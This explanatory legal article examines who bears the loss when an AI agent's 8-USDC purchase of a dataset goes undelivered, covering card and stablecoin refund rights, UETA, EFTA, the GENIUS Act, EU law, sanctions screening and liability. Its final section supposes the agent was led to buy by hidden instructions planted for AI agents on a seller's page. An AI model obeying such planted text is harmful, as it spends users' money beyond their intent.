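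This right covers credit cards but not debit cards. A debit card user would have to rely on the card network's own rules, which usually let the bank reclaim the money from the shop's bank.

Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, the payment processor generally doesn't judge disputes between buyers and sellers and has no obligation to resolve them. The record of the user's approval wouldn't settle this dispute, because the shop would still need evidence that it delivered the dataset.

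No intermediary can reverse the USDC transfer, so the user would depend on the seller to return the $8. Paxos, a stablecoin company that converts payments for Stripe's merchants, can process a refund, but under its *Settlement Services Terms and Conditions* it accepts no responsibility for the customer's dispute.

According to ConductAtlas (2026), Coinbase added disclosures for California residents to its terms in July 2026. Coinbase warns them that virtual currency transactions may be irreversible and refers unresolved complaints to the state's financial regulator. But a complaint about Coinbase wouldn't make the seller deliver the dataset.

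Escrow doesn't necessarily help either. Coinbase says its facilitator now supports the upto scheme on Solana by using an escrow deposit. The buyer gets back $5 if the seller charges $3 out of a possible $8, but gets nothing back if the seller claims all $8 and delivers nothing. Coinbase's software for Ethereum-compatible networks also includes a scheme called "auth-capture", a term from card payments. It would help this user only if the seller had to deliver before collecting.

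### Can software make a contract?

To claim the $8 from the seller, the user needs a contract with it, even though the user may never have heard of the seller before the purchase. US law handles this well. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without a person's review, which fits the research agent well.

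The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that also covers New York. Under it, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds.

Under settled law, therefore, software can form a contract. This helps the user when a seller doesn't deliver, but it can also hold the user to an unwanted purchase. If the agent had bought an $8 dataset that the user didn't need, and the seller had delivered it, the user would probably have to pay for it.

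UETA lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 80 reports instead of eight from a website that gives them no chance to correct the order. The rule doesn't cover mistakes made by a person's own agent.

It is less clear how far the law will treat a language model as an ordinary program. Under UETA's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also expected that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. Courts have not yet tested that freedom on agents that choose their own sellers.

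### Unauthorized transfers

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers when someone takes money from their bank accounts without permission. For example, a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50. Whether the act applies to AgentCore wallets is disputed.

The first issue is whether USDC counts as "funds". In *Rider v. Uphold* (2023), a federal court in New York held that cryptocurrency can. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed an interpretation that would have covered stablecoins and some crypto wallets, but withdrew it that May.

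The user would also have to show that a financial institution holds the wallet as an account or has agreed to provide the transfers. Coinbase and Privy could reply that they only provide software and the user holds the money. The user could answer that no payment leaves the wallet without the provider's signing system. Both arguments are reasonable, and the result might depend on how the wallet divides control of the keys.

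Even if the user in this case won both arguments, they would still lose. A transfer is unauthorized under the act only if the person who starts it has no actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The user got no benefit from the $8 payment, but had given the app permission to make it. The act would matter much more if a thief had stolen the developer's credentials and sent the $8 to their own wallet.

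### Stablecoin regulation

The GENIUS Act, which became law on July 18, 2025, is the main US law on stablecoins. It requires issuers to back each dollar of stablecoins with at least a dollar of safe assets, publish monthly reports on those reserves and redeem the tokens for money. These rules make it more likely that 8 USDC will still be worth $8 when the agent spends it, but they don't entitle the user to a refund if the seller fails to deliver.

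The act gave regulators until July 18, 2026 to write the detailed rules. The act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue their final rules, whichever is sooner. The rules cover things such as reserves, capital and money laundering, so they are unlikely to change the outcome of this case.

Issuers must be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order, which could help in a larger fraud. A court is unlikely to order Circle, which issues USDC, to freeze $8, but it might if the same seller had taken $8 from each of 10,000 users and left the $80,000 in one wallet.

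### The position in the European Union

A consumer in the EU has a clearer claim against the seller. Under the 2019 directive on digital content, a buyer who doesn't receive the data must normally ask the seller to supply it. If the seller still doesn't supply it promptly, the buyer can end the contract and is entitled to a refund within 14 days. The directive's definition of a price includes digital representations of value, so paying in USDC shouldn't defeat the claim. The directive doesn't cover business purchases, and a consumer still has to find the seller to make a claim.

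The EU's stablecoin law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), has applied to issuers since June 2024. It gives holders of a dollar stablecoin such as USDC the right to redeem it at face value. Like the GENIUS Act, it protects the token's value but not the quality of what is bought with it.

MiCA also treats these tokens as electronic money, which can bring them under the EU's payment services law. In 2025, the European Banking Authority took the view that a wallet a crypto company holds for a customer can be a payment account. That would give the customer a right to refunds of unauthorized payments. Self-custodial wallets are harder to classify this way. Either way, the right would not cover the $8 payment, because it was authorized.

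### Identity and sanctions checks

An AI agent has no passport or date of birth, so identity checks have to cover the people and companies behind it. To create a wallet in AWS's setup example, the developer supplies a user ID and an email address, which don't prove who the user is. A company that sells the user USDC for ordinary money may ask for identification, but someone could also fund the wallet with USDC from another wallet.

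Coinbase also screens each payment that goes through its facilitator and declines those involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. The list of sanctioned addresses comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. The x402 protocol itself doesn't require this screening, as CryptoSlate points out, so a seller that settles its own payments has to arrange it.

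These checks cover wallet addresses rather than people, so a sanctioned seller with a new wallet could pass them until someone connected the wallet to the seller. They also happen after the agent has chosen a seller and signed the payment, which is late for a developer who wants to avoid dealing with sanctioned sellers altogether.

Coinbase's 2024 terms make companies that use its developer tools fully responsible for screening their own customers and suppliers, so developers shouldn't assume that the facilitator has done this. Screening is harder when an agent finds sellers during a task, because the developer can't review them beforehand. The application could check each seller's address before it calls ProcessPayment.

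US sanctions law can penalize a company that didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. If the $8 went to a sanctioned seller, the developer couldn't avoid liability just by showing that software made the choice. But OFAC considers the size of the payment and the company's precautions when it decides on a penalty.

Developers may also need a licence to handle other people's money. Privy's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans customers from acting as money transmitters without one. Under 2019 guidance from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, whether a company counts as a money transmitter depends partly on whether it has total independent control over the money. A developer with delegated signing can send USDC without asking the user each time, but the user can revoke the permission or withdraw the balance, so the developer seems to lack total control. However, Privy doesn't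 guarantee that every such arrangement will count as self-custodial for the developer. How the control test applies to AI agents is largely untested.

### When the agent is at fault

So far, only the seller has done anything wrong. Now suppose the agent bought the dataset because the seller's web page contained hidden instructions to AI agents, and a competent person would have ignored them. The seller is still responsible for the $8, but if the seller has disappeared, the user or the developer must bear the loss. Legal scholars and lawmakers disagree about how to divide responsibility in cases like this.

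Under the approach in UETA's comments, the person who uses the agent is responsible. The user chose the agent, gave it a budget and benefits when it works. Sellers also need to be able to rely on a signed payment, because they can't investigate the instructions behind each one. But the user probably can't test whether the agent will follow hidden instructions, while the developer can.

**The agent's authority should have limits.** In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that courts should treat artificial agents like human agents. A person who hires a human agent isn't bound by everything the agent does, especially if the other side should have realized that the agent was exceeding their authority. This rule would help the user against a seller that planted instructions for the agent, but less against an honest seller, who normally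 sees only a valid payment for the right amount.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, generally holds the person who uses an automated system responsible for its actions. An optional provision makes an exception if that person couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known this. The model law has no force in a country until that country adopts it.

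**The company that deploys the agent should meet the same standard as if it had used a person.** Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for this standard in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), because a company could otherwise reduce its legal responsibility by replacing careful employees with careless software. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about fares. That case concerned a company's statements to its own customer, so it offers only limited guidance on an agent that spends a customer's money elsewhere.

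The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software developers more responsible for defective products. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and compensates people for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as the $8. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some claims about AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

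There is a good practical case for making the developer responsible for small purchases. The developer chooses the model, the safeguards and the sellers the agent may use, and it can spread the cost of failures over many users. If one in 1,000 purchases at $8 failed, refunding the failed ones would add 0.8 cents to the cost of each purchase. The developer would also have to guard against users who falsely claim that their data never arrived, but it should be able to check many of those claims easily against its logs.
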